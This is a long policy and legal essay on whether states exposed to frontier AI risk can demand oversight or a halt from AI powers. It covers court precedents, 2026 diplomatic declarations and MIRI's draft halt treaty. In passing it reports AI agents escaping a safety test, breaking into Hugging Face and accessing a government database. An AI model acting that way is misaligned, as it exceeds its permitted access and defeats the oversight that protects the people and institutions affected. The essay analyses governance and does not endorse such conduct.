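Druzin and colleagues are imprecise about the evidence for the risk. They write that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or more. That survey asked whether such a catastrophe was plausible but did not ask for odds. The 10% figure seems to come from a second survey that they cite alongside it.

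Exposed states do not need to show a high probability of catastrophe to argue that other governments must look into AI risk. Under the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change, "plausible indications" are enough to require a government to look into a risk, and a government can find them in the UN scientific panel's report and in the developers' own incident disclosures. How much a government must then do is less clear. The Court called the duty on climate change stringent because science had established the danger beyond dispute. Estimates of extinction from AI run from 0.38% by 2100 to more than 10% within a decade, and an AI power could argue that such a wide range requires only study and monitoring. The exposed states can reply that the standard also rises with the severity of the harm, and that extinction is the most severe harm.

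The status of precaution is also doubtful. Druzin and colleagues need it to be a general principle of law, but the Court treated it as part of due diligence and avoided calling it a general principle. They could drop the claim and lose little, since due diligence now requires most of the same conduct. A government could also use precaution to argue against a long halt, calling it reckless if the delay would lead to deaths that advanced medicine might prevent.

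Judges have been wary of states that act alone on an uncertain fear. In 1989 Hungary abandoned its share of a Danube dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia, and later defended the decision by citing ecological dangers. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's worries were serious but held that the peril was too uncertain and that Hungary could have dealt with it in other ways. An excluded state that broke a treaty with an AI power, or sabotaged a data centre, and then pleaded necessity would need considerably stronger evidence that the danger was real and that it had no other way to deal with it.

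### Private companies

Companies develop almost all frontier AI, and customary law on cross-border harm does not bind them. A government can still be in breach, because the breach is its own failure to control the company. In the climate opinion, the Court said that the question of attributing a company's acts to the state does not arise.

The United States helped establish this rule. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other warships for the Confederacy, and after the war the United States demanded compensation from Britain. Its lawyers told the arbitrators in Geneva that Britain had owed "a diligence proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". Britain answered that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators largely sided with the Americans and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty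 to amend its laws if they were too weak. Britain paid $15.5 million in gold.

The United States won again in 1941, when arbitrators held Canada responsible for a privately owned smelter in British Columbia whose fumes had damaged farms and forests in Washington State, and ordered that the smelter stop causing damage there. In 1986, after a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse poisoned the Rhine, the Swiss government admitted that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough. If the United States now said it could not be held responsible for OpenAI, it would be contradicting more than a century of its own practice.

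### Whether software causes physical harm

The Commission's articles apply only to harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude complaints about interest rates and trade policy. It added that the harm must follow from the activity's physical nature, not from a later policy decision. The articles therefore cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode, but not the risk that its owner will use it in a war.

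On that distinction, much of the danger from AI falls outside the articles. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, a person's decision comes between the model's development and the harm. The same is true of a missile strike on a rival's data centre. Loss of control looks more like the explosion, since an AI system that shuts down a power grid abroad against its developer's wishes does harm that nobody chose. A strict reader would still object that code does not spread like smoke. Though nobody has tested this in court, the sensible reading is probably that deaths and wrecked equipment count however they are caused, while stolen data does not.

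The environmental duty in the climate opinion has a similar gap. The judges spoke of the climate system, the atmosphere and the high seas. An AI disaster could ruin the environment, but most people who fear one are mainly worried about harm to people.

An older case avoids both problems. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. The Court held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. Its wider rule, which mentions neither the environment nor physical consequences, was that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The rule does require knowledge, which the disclosures of 2026 help exposed states to show. A government that has read OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in knows that models trained on its territory can escape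 a test and attack outsiders. Hugging Face is American, so the attack on it wronged no foreign state. The takeover of the German-language wiki came closer to cross-border harm, but the damage was slight.

### People outside the country

Druzin and colleagues rely on the right to life, which most clearly protects people inside the AI powers. The United States plainly owes that protection to a Texan, but whether it owes the same to a Kenyan depends on how far human rights duties extend beyond a state's borders, a long-disputed question that the climate opinion did not settle. The judges said that each treaty must be read on its own terms and that customary law has a different scope. Jamali, in *Caution and Silence*, reads this as deciding to stay within settled doctrine and leave the question to later cases.

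Regional courts disagree about whether a state has jurisdiction over people it harms abroad. Six young Portuguese people sued 33 states over climate change at the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected the case in 2024 because they had not first exhausted the remedies available in Portugal and the other 32 states had no jurisdiction over them. The court feared that a wider rule would turn the European convention into a global climate treaty. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken the opposite view in 2017, that people harmed abroad fall within the jurisdiction of the state that controls the harmful activity. The UN committee on children's rights reasoned similarly in 2021, in a climate complaint that it dismissed on other grounds.

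The broader approach makes more sense for AI. The United States controls the data centre but not Nairobi, so a test based on control of the victim would excuse nearly every cross-border danger. But the treaties that have been read broadly bind the AI powers unequally or not at all. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights or the Convention on the Rights of the Child. It has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting the right to life, but has long denied that the covenant applies outside American territory. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

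Jamali avoids this problem by using customary environmental law, where a state's duties do not depend on its control over the victims. This helps governments more than individuals, because states owe the duty to other states. Kenya could bring a claim on behalf of its people, but a Kenyan could bring her own only in an American court. The Commission's articles would help her there, since they forbid a state to reject claimants because of their nationality or because the harm would happen abroad.

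### Finding a court

A state with a good claim also needs a court that can hear it, and the defendant state must consent even when the duty at issue is owed to all states. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's authority in the 1980s, during a case Nicaragua brought over American support for rebels there. China has not given general acceptance.

A state could more easily sue over AI developed outside the two leading countries, the United States and China. Britain, for example, accepts the authority of the International Court of Justice, with exceptions, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Austria, which also accepts the Court's authority, could in principle sue Britain for failing to regulate the company. The suit would be of limited use if the company could move the work to California.

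The excluded states could also seek an advisory opinion, and they have more than enough votes in the General Assembly to request one. No UN body is known to have asked the Court about AI. A well-drafted question might cover what states must do to prevent loss of control of AI systems on their territory, and the legal consequences if they fail. The judges could then say whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm applies to harm done by software.

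A government has two reasons to hesitate. The Court might give an answer that helps the AI powers, as its 1996 opinion partly helped the nuclear powers by declining to say that using nuclear weapons was unlawful in every case. An opinion also takes time. The climate opinion came six years after students proposed it and two years and four months after the Assembly requested it. Six years ago, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3. If the Assembly asked this month and the judges took as long to answer, the opinion would come in the spring of 2029.

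### Whether a court could order a halt

If a court did have the power to decide, and found that the United States had let a company train a dangerous model without a proper assessment, the United States would have to end the breach. Because the breach would be the failure to assess and regulate, the government could comply by doing both. A judge might reasonably order the training to stop in the meantime, but that order would lapse once the government had complied.

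A court may find that a state failed to inform its neighbour of a project and still let the project continue. In the pulp mill case, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had authorised the mills without first informing Argentina, as a treaty required. Argentina wanted the remaining mill dismantled, but the Court decided that declaring the breach was sufficient and let the mill keep running, because Argentina had not proved that it caused pollution in violation of the treaty.

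A longer halt would need a stronger finding, that no careful government could allow the work at all. The law leaves room for this. The Commission put preventing harm ahead of reducing the risk, and under its articles a state should refuse or withdraw permission where necessary. If nobody can show how people would keep control of a superintelligent system, then taking all reasonable measures might mean not building one. The AI powers would answer that states should also weigh the benefits of an activity under the articles, and that the probability is in dispute. That answer looks weaker against a chance of extinction than it did for a hydroelectric dam. Judges would still have to decide whether to accept it, after a breach, on evidence that the developers mostly hold.

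Such an order would bind only the state that lost. If Kenya won a halt against the United States, China could continue until another government won a case against it.

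## What governments without frontier AI asked for in 2026

No government seems to have sued another over AI, but on 21 September 2026 Kenya's president, William Ruto, and 21 other leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks companies, governments and the United Nations for closer supervision of the most advanced systems. Summits in Paris and Barbados followed within nine weeks, and Britain announced a plan for 2027. Governments chose their own words on these occasions, so the texts and speeches are the best evidence of which remedy the excluded states want, or at least which one they will ask for in public.

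### The September call

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb started the call. NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that a few days earlier Støre had said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

The first signatories came from 20 countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Germany, Canada, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The 20 countries have about 490 million people, or 6% of humanity, and a little over 9% if von der Leyen's signature covers the whole European Union. None of the ten most populous countries signed at the launch, so the call falls far short of the solid majority of the world's people whose agreement Häggström wants. Other countries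 could still sign, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 a day later, so one more may have joined. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then.

The leaders point to AI systems that recently got around safety tests and broke into real computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. They first ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and assessment by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. "Mandatory" suggests a law, but the leaders do not say who would pass it. A duty to test before deployment would also not have covered the unreleased research model behind the July break-in.

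They then ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust. This access may be the most useful part of the call for a government like Kenya's, which now depends on what others choose to publish.

The last request is for members of the United Nations to build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability that tests can detect in a model, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

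The signatories do not propose giving the governments in that meeting the power to forbid anything, and the meeting would take place after a model had crossed the threshold. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state must notify others before it issues a permit, so the signatories asked for less on timing than international lawyers had already proposed. They asked for more on verification, because the articles give an exposed state information but no right to send inspectors. All three requests are for oversight, and the word "explore" makes the most ambitious one easy to put off.

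### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister and a signatory of the September call, disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, this incident gave a foreign government its own grounds for complaint.

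Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He also asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments about new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That condition on building goes further than anything in the September call, because it applies before the model exists and puts the burden of proof on the developer. In Xinhua's account, Altman did not propose that anyone outside the company judge the evidence.

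Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted states to be able to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and for notification of serious incidents. The only prohibition he proposed was a narrow agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons. A 1972 convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means, and the agreement would not stop anyone from training a more capable model. Supporters of the tiering argument could accept the agreement without objection.

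Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, which record what an agent did. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about its "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few countries and the rest. He therefore wanted more open-source AI, and he warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

The executives were therefore also asking for oversight, and Altman asked for a stricter rule than the governments had. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, took the companies' warnings as proof that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

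Ten of the Council's 15 members are elected and have no veto. allAfrica's *Liberia Flexes Diplomatic Muscle At UN* (2026) lists the elected members in 2026 as Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had signed the September call. Liberia had not, but its ambassador, Lewis Brown, urged the Council not to let "the cost of today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Press accounts of the speech mention no specific remedy.

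Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected most of what the others had asked for. He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He offered allies and partners a share in the benefits instead. The summer's disclosures had not changed his position. A year earlier, he had said at the United Nations that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

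China was more welcoming and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against cliques that force others to take sides. He urged governments to promote open-source models, the kind that China favours, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. Such models are valuable to an excluded state because the United States cannot switch off a model that Kenya, for example, has already downloaded. But they give Kenya no say over what Chinese laboratories train next, and their spread adds to the risk of misuse.

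According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any international dialogue to work by consensus. Consensus would let an AI power block any proposal it disliked.

### Why the Council cannot bind the AI powers

The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose a duty on a state that objects, because every member agrees under the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto, can only recommend. But a binding Council decision needs nine of 15 votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. The permanent members are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, so either of the two AI powers, the United States and China, can defeat any resolution that would limit it.

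The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so France could put frontier AI on the Security Council's agenda without American approval. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only when the Council is recommending how to settle the dispute peacefully. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution urging it to comply with the International Court of Justice's ruling against it in the case brought by Nicaragua. Abolishing the veto would require the consent of the states that hold it, because every permanent member must ratify a change to the Charter.

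The Security Council can still bind all other states. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could impose similar rules on advanced chips or model weights if the United States and China agreed, and the other 191 UN members would have to obey. The UN could therefore use its strongest legal power to act on the tiering argument, but not on the claim that the AI powers are the danger.

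### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, France gathered governments and companies in Paris to sign a declaration of its own. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All of them except France had backed the September call. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories were not among the first signatories.

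The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. That could help governments that lack their own testers compare models without depending on each developer's choice of tests.

They also promised strict compliance with safety standards "across the model lifecycle", which on a natural reading includes training and internal use. This closes a gap in the September call, whose testing duty begins at deployment. But "competent national authorities" would set or recognise the standards and supervise compliance, with help from independent evaluators. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most powerful such authority is the American government, which did not sign. Canada can now say that OpenAI has accepted a duty, but it would depend on somebody else to enforce it in California.

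Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. A developer's ability to shut down its own model is a useful safeguard, but it does not give a government abroad the right to have the model shut down.

President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government had signed by 23 November. Ministers from Britain and Norway made an even looser commitment on 12 November, agreeing to share methods of testing advanced AI. Their *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) "does not create rights or obligations" under any law.

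### Washington and Beijing talk without the others

China's president, Xi Jinping, was on his way to Washington as the Security Council met. After his summit with President Donald Trump, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal narrow.

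The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

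Russia's president also came to Shenzhen. The columnist Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), called the three-way meeting "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled much of Europe's future without most of the countries concerned. He found the meeting inconsequential, because the three agreed on nothing significant, but also chilling. A few days later, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said more generally that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them.

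States excluded from the talks can still benefit from them. If an AI system attacked a Chinese network, a working channel might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident, which would make everyone safer. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 served the same purpose. But a private channel carries only the incidents that concern its two users. The public accounts describe nothing that would oblige either government to tell Australia that an agent had entered an Australian database.

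### The Manchester Compact

Britain fits awkwardly among governments without frontier AI because Google DeepMind is based there. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*.

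One advantage of the G20 over the September call and the Paris declaration is that the United States and China are both members. India, Indonesia and Brazil are too. But the G20 works by consensus, cannot bind anyone, and has no seat for Norway, Singapore or Barbados. Kenya takes part only through the African Union.

Despite its title, the compact's announced contents are all forms of oversight. A limit would need some consequence for breaching it, and Burnham has not yet announced one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. That delay would weaken a British complaint under the 2001 articles. If Britain wants binding limits, it could begin with the frontier laboratory in London.

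### Requests that went beyond oversight

The most far-reaching request came from Barbados, which hosted an AI safety summit with the United Nations in Bridgetown on 23 November. An interviewer asked Mottley whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and explained that the ability to say "No more" had to be a condition of the sale.

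The switch would give Barbados a veto only over the use of a product within the country. The government could disconnect a model that Barbadian banks and ministries had bought, but it could not use the switch to stop the laboratory from training a successor, or to stop an agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from a data centre in Texas. Mottley's demand for payment covers such an attack. Compensation comes after the harm, so it cannot repair an extinction, though the prospect of large bills might make a developer more careful beforehand. It also fits none of the three remedies, since a laboratory could pay every claim and carry on.

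Macron made a firmer proposal in a video message to the same summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market. The European Union already has this power, and developers would face more pressure if other governments had it too. Like Mottley's switch, a market ban would affect only what a company wants to sell.

Barrot came closer to the idea of a halt in September, when he told the Security Council that the development of AI capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Bridgetown that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this principle would require developers to stop whenever safety work fell behind. It would probably require a halt now, since the UN's scientific panel warned in September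 that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

Barrot asked for common rules and safeguards under the United Nations. Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a risk framework with shared tests, transparency and independent oversight, and to complete it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

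The explicit demands for a halt came from outside government. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' calls but asked for much more: licences before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives, and an end to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports that more than 60 groups and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI. No government used the autumn's main texts to ask for a veto over another state's training run or for a halt that binds everyone. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would create such a veto or halt, but not for any government.

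### Whether governments think oversight is all they are owed

One explanation is that most governments believe oversight is the right remedy. It is close to what international law already gives them, as their lawyers have presumably told them. Governments that value their own freedom of action also have good reason not to establish a right of veto, because other states could use it against them. If Kenya could forbid a data centre in Texas because of the danger to Kenyans, a neighbour might claim the right to forbid a Kenyan dam or power station.

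Many of these governments also want the technology. The September signatories insist that controls must not widen the gap in countries' access to AI's benefits. The Bridgetown participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, and Mottley said every country should have the chance to build AI on its own terms. A binding halt on frontier work would restrict that chance. A government that sees AI mainly as something it lacks will not make a halt its first priority.

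The other explanation is that governments ask for oversight because they depend on American and Chinese AI. Washington showed in June that it could cut off foreign users with one letter, so when Kratsios offered allies a share in the benefits, they already knew that the share could be withdrawn. Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that the dominance of the two AI powers will make this worse. A government in that position might privately want a halt and still not ask for one. Even if it valued a halt ten times as highly as oversight, it would do better to ask for oversight if it thought that request was more than ten times as likely to succeed. What governments request is therefore weak evidence of what they think they are owed.

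Kazakhstan and South Africa have both presided over the nuclear ban treaty, and both signed the September call. They demand the abolition of nuclear weapons, but on AI they ask for standards and verification. Demanding abolition means defying the same great powers, which suggests that timidity alone does not explain why they haven't demanded an AI ban. They have given up nuclear weapons and do not buy them from anyone, but they expect their hospitals and companies to use AI. They may ask for less on AI because they want it, because they fear losing it, or because they doubt it is as dangerous as a nuclear war.

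Governments will ask for binding rules on AI when the rules would not take away their access to the models they use. In September, for example, ministers at a New York forum called for negotiations on a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, according to Aguirre's institute.

Dependence probably explains the cautious wording of the texts, and why neither the September call nor the opening commitments of the Paris declaration accuses any state. It seems less able to explain why the governments did not ask for a halt, which many of them would have reason to refuse even if Washington offered it. Nor did the least dependent governments ask for the most. France, which has the best model-maker outside the two AI powers and a veto of its own, went a little further than its neighbours, but Barbados, which has almost no leverage, went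 further still, perhaps because a switch over its own purchases threatened nobody else.

A larger group of governments could test whether dependence limits their requests by asking together. Brookings argues that middle powers can keep a meaningful degree of choice by acting collectively. Washington would have a lot to lose if it cut off a coalition that included the European Union's market and the chip industry's suppliers, the way it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. If such a coalition still asked only for standards and incident reports, it would be hard to keep blaming dependence.

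## Draft treaties for a halt, and who would decide under them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the most detailed draft treaty for a binding halt in November 2025, which puts the United States and China in charge. Under a proposal from the same year, middle powers would start without those two, on the assumption that both will refuse at first. Both plans would stop much the same work. For a country like Kenya, they differ in whom it could ask for help and what would happen if its request were ignored.

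### What the MIRI draft would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the computation used to train a model, which inspectors can measure, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Members would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need permission, and smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than $10^{23}$ operations.

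MIRI's team set the ceiling low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, to allow for better algorithms. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that today takes $3^5=243$ times as much computation. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much more efficient to train, and work on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as finding drugs, could continue.

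Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, into declared buildings where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, which a data centre with 100,000 of them could do in less than three hours. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible while so few companies can make them.

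Banned research is harder to find than a data centre, because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. MIRI's team proposes interviewing former AI researchers, placing auditors in the organisations that used to employ them, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. The asylum clause is probably the most useful. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of workers, and Western governments learned its true size only from defectors.

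The team thought its draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. But monitoring training is enough only while existing models can't do much to advance AI research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that they already can. A halt signed now would have to control how people run existing models, which the draft avoids because it would require more invasive inspections. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* asks whether states would accept even the monitoring needed for a ban on new training, and suggests that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities.

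### A council of two

An Executive Council with two members, the United States and China, would govern only by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work, and either member could veto that body's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve, in writing and on site, every training run between the two limits. A Kenyan laboratory that wanted to train a mid-sized Swahili model, for example, would need signatures from both countries' inspectors.

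Other members would have few ways to take part. The Council could invite some of them to join a debate. Any member could recommend an amendment, but the Council could ignore it. All members could attend a review conference every three years. Each would send a representative to the division that decides which research is off limits, but either Council member could veto its decisions. Taiwan might not be a member, despite its chip factories. MIRI's team suggests that Taiwan could promise to follow the rules and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear materials.

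The team defends this design as realistic because no halt can work without the two leading powers. It also says that requiring few signatures lets the rules change quickly when the technology does. The Council could grow to include states with particular power or leverage, but each new member would get a veto, so the first two would have good reason to keep it small.

Inspections can be approved quickly without giving the powers so much control over them. MIRI's team modelled its challenge inspections, short-notice visits to suspected sites, on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and the accused state takes no part in the vote. Under the MIRI draft, both Council members must agree to an inspection, even when one of them is the accused.

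### Kenya and the Texas run

Suppose Kenya has joined the treaty and learns that an American company is about to start a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in Texas, a hundred times the limit. The United States would be breaking the treaty merely by allowing the run, so Kenya would start with a much stronger legal case than it has today.

Kenya would know little about the run. The technical body must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing. It may tell other members which tests it has done and summarise the results, but it doesn't have to. Its head can release more if doing so would reduce the chance of extinction, though the Council can dismiss the head.

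Kenya could write to Washington, which would have to acknowledge the letter within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was poor, Kenya could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, but the United States could refuse it. The technical body could order the company to pause, but the United States could veto the order. Even full cooperation might come too late, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s would finish the training run in about twelve days. Waiting five days for an explanation and one more for access to the site would take up half of that time.

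If Washington ignored the complaint, Kenya's best hope would be China, which would have all the data, its own intelligence services and as much to fear from the run as Kenya. If China also did nothing, Kenya could leave the treaty, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters, and leaving would not stop the run.

Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may take what the draft calls Protective Actions without the Council's prior approval. It may hack the project, seize its chips or, in the worst case, bomb it. Force is a last resort, and the member must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Kenya would therefore be freer to attack the Texas data centre than to inspect it, but it lacks the means to attack, and the few members that might have them would be very unlikely to bomb the United States on Kenya's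 behalf.

### Who would end the halt

The treaty would have no expiry date. MIRI's team suggests that any resumption of development should require years of success in AI alignment, broad agreement that its methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious project that the whole world can monitor. These conditions appear in the discussion of the draft, not in its articles. An amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. They would have to send the other parties an explanation, but those parties could not block it.

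This repeats part of the wrong that the excluded states complain about. While the halt lasts, Kenya faces less danger than it does now, but it loses the possible benefit of better AI without having a say. Once the two powers decide that superintelligence is safe enough to build, everyone else is again exposed to a risk they had no vote on. By then the members would have handed over their chip registers and allowed foreign inspectors into their laboratories, so they might have less leverage than before.

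Requiring every member to agree before work resumed would bring back Hansson's veto dilemma, since one refusal would make the halt permanent. A better fix would be to let the two powers lower the limits on their own, as they may need to do in a hurry, but require a majority of members to raise them. The vote would not sacrifice the speed that MIRI's team values, because nobody needs to resume training within days. It would, however, make Washington and Beijing less willing to sign, because Kenya and its neighbours would gain some control over when the largest American and Chinese companies could resume work.
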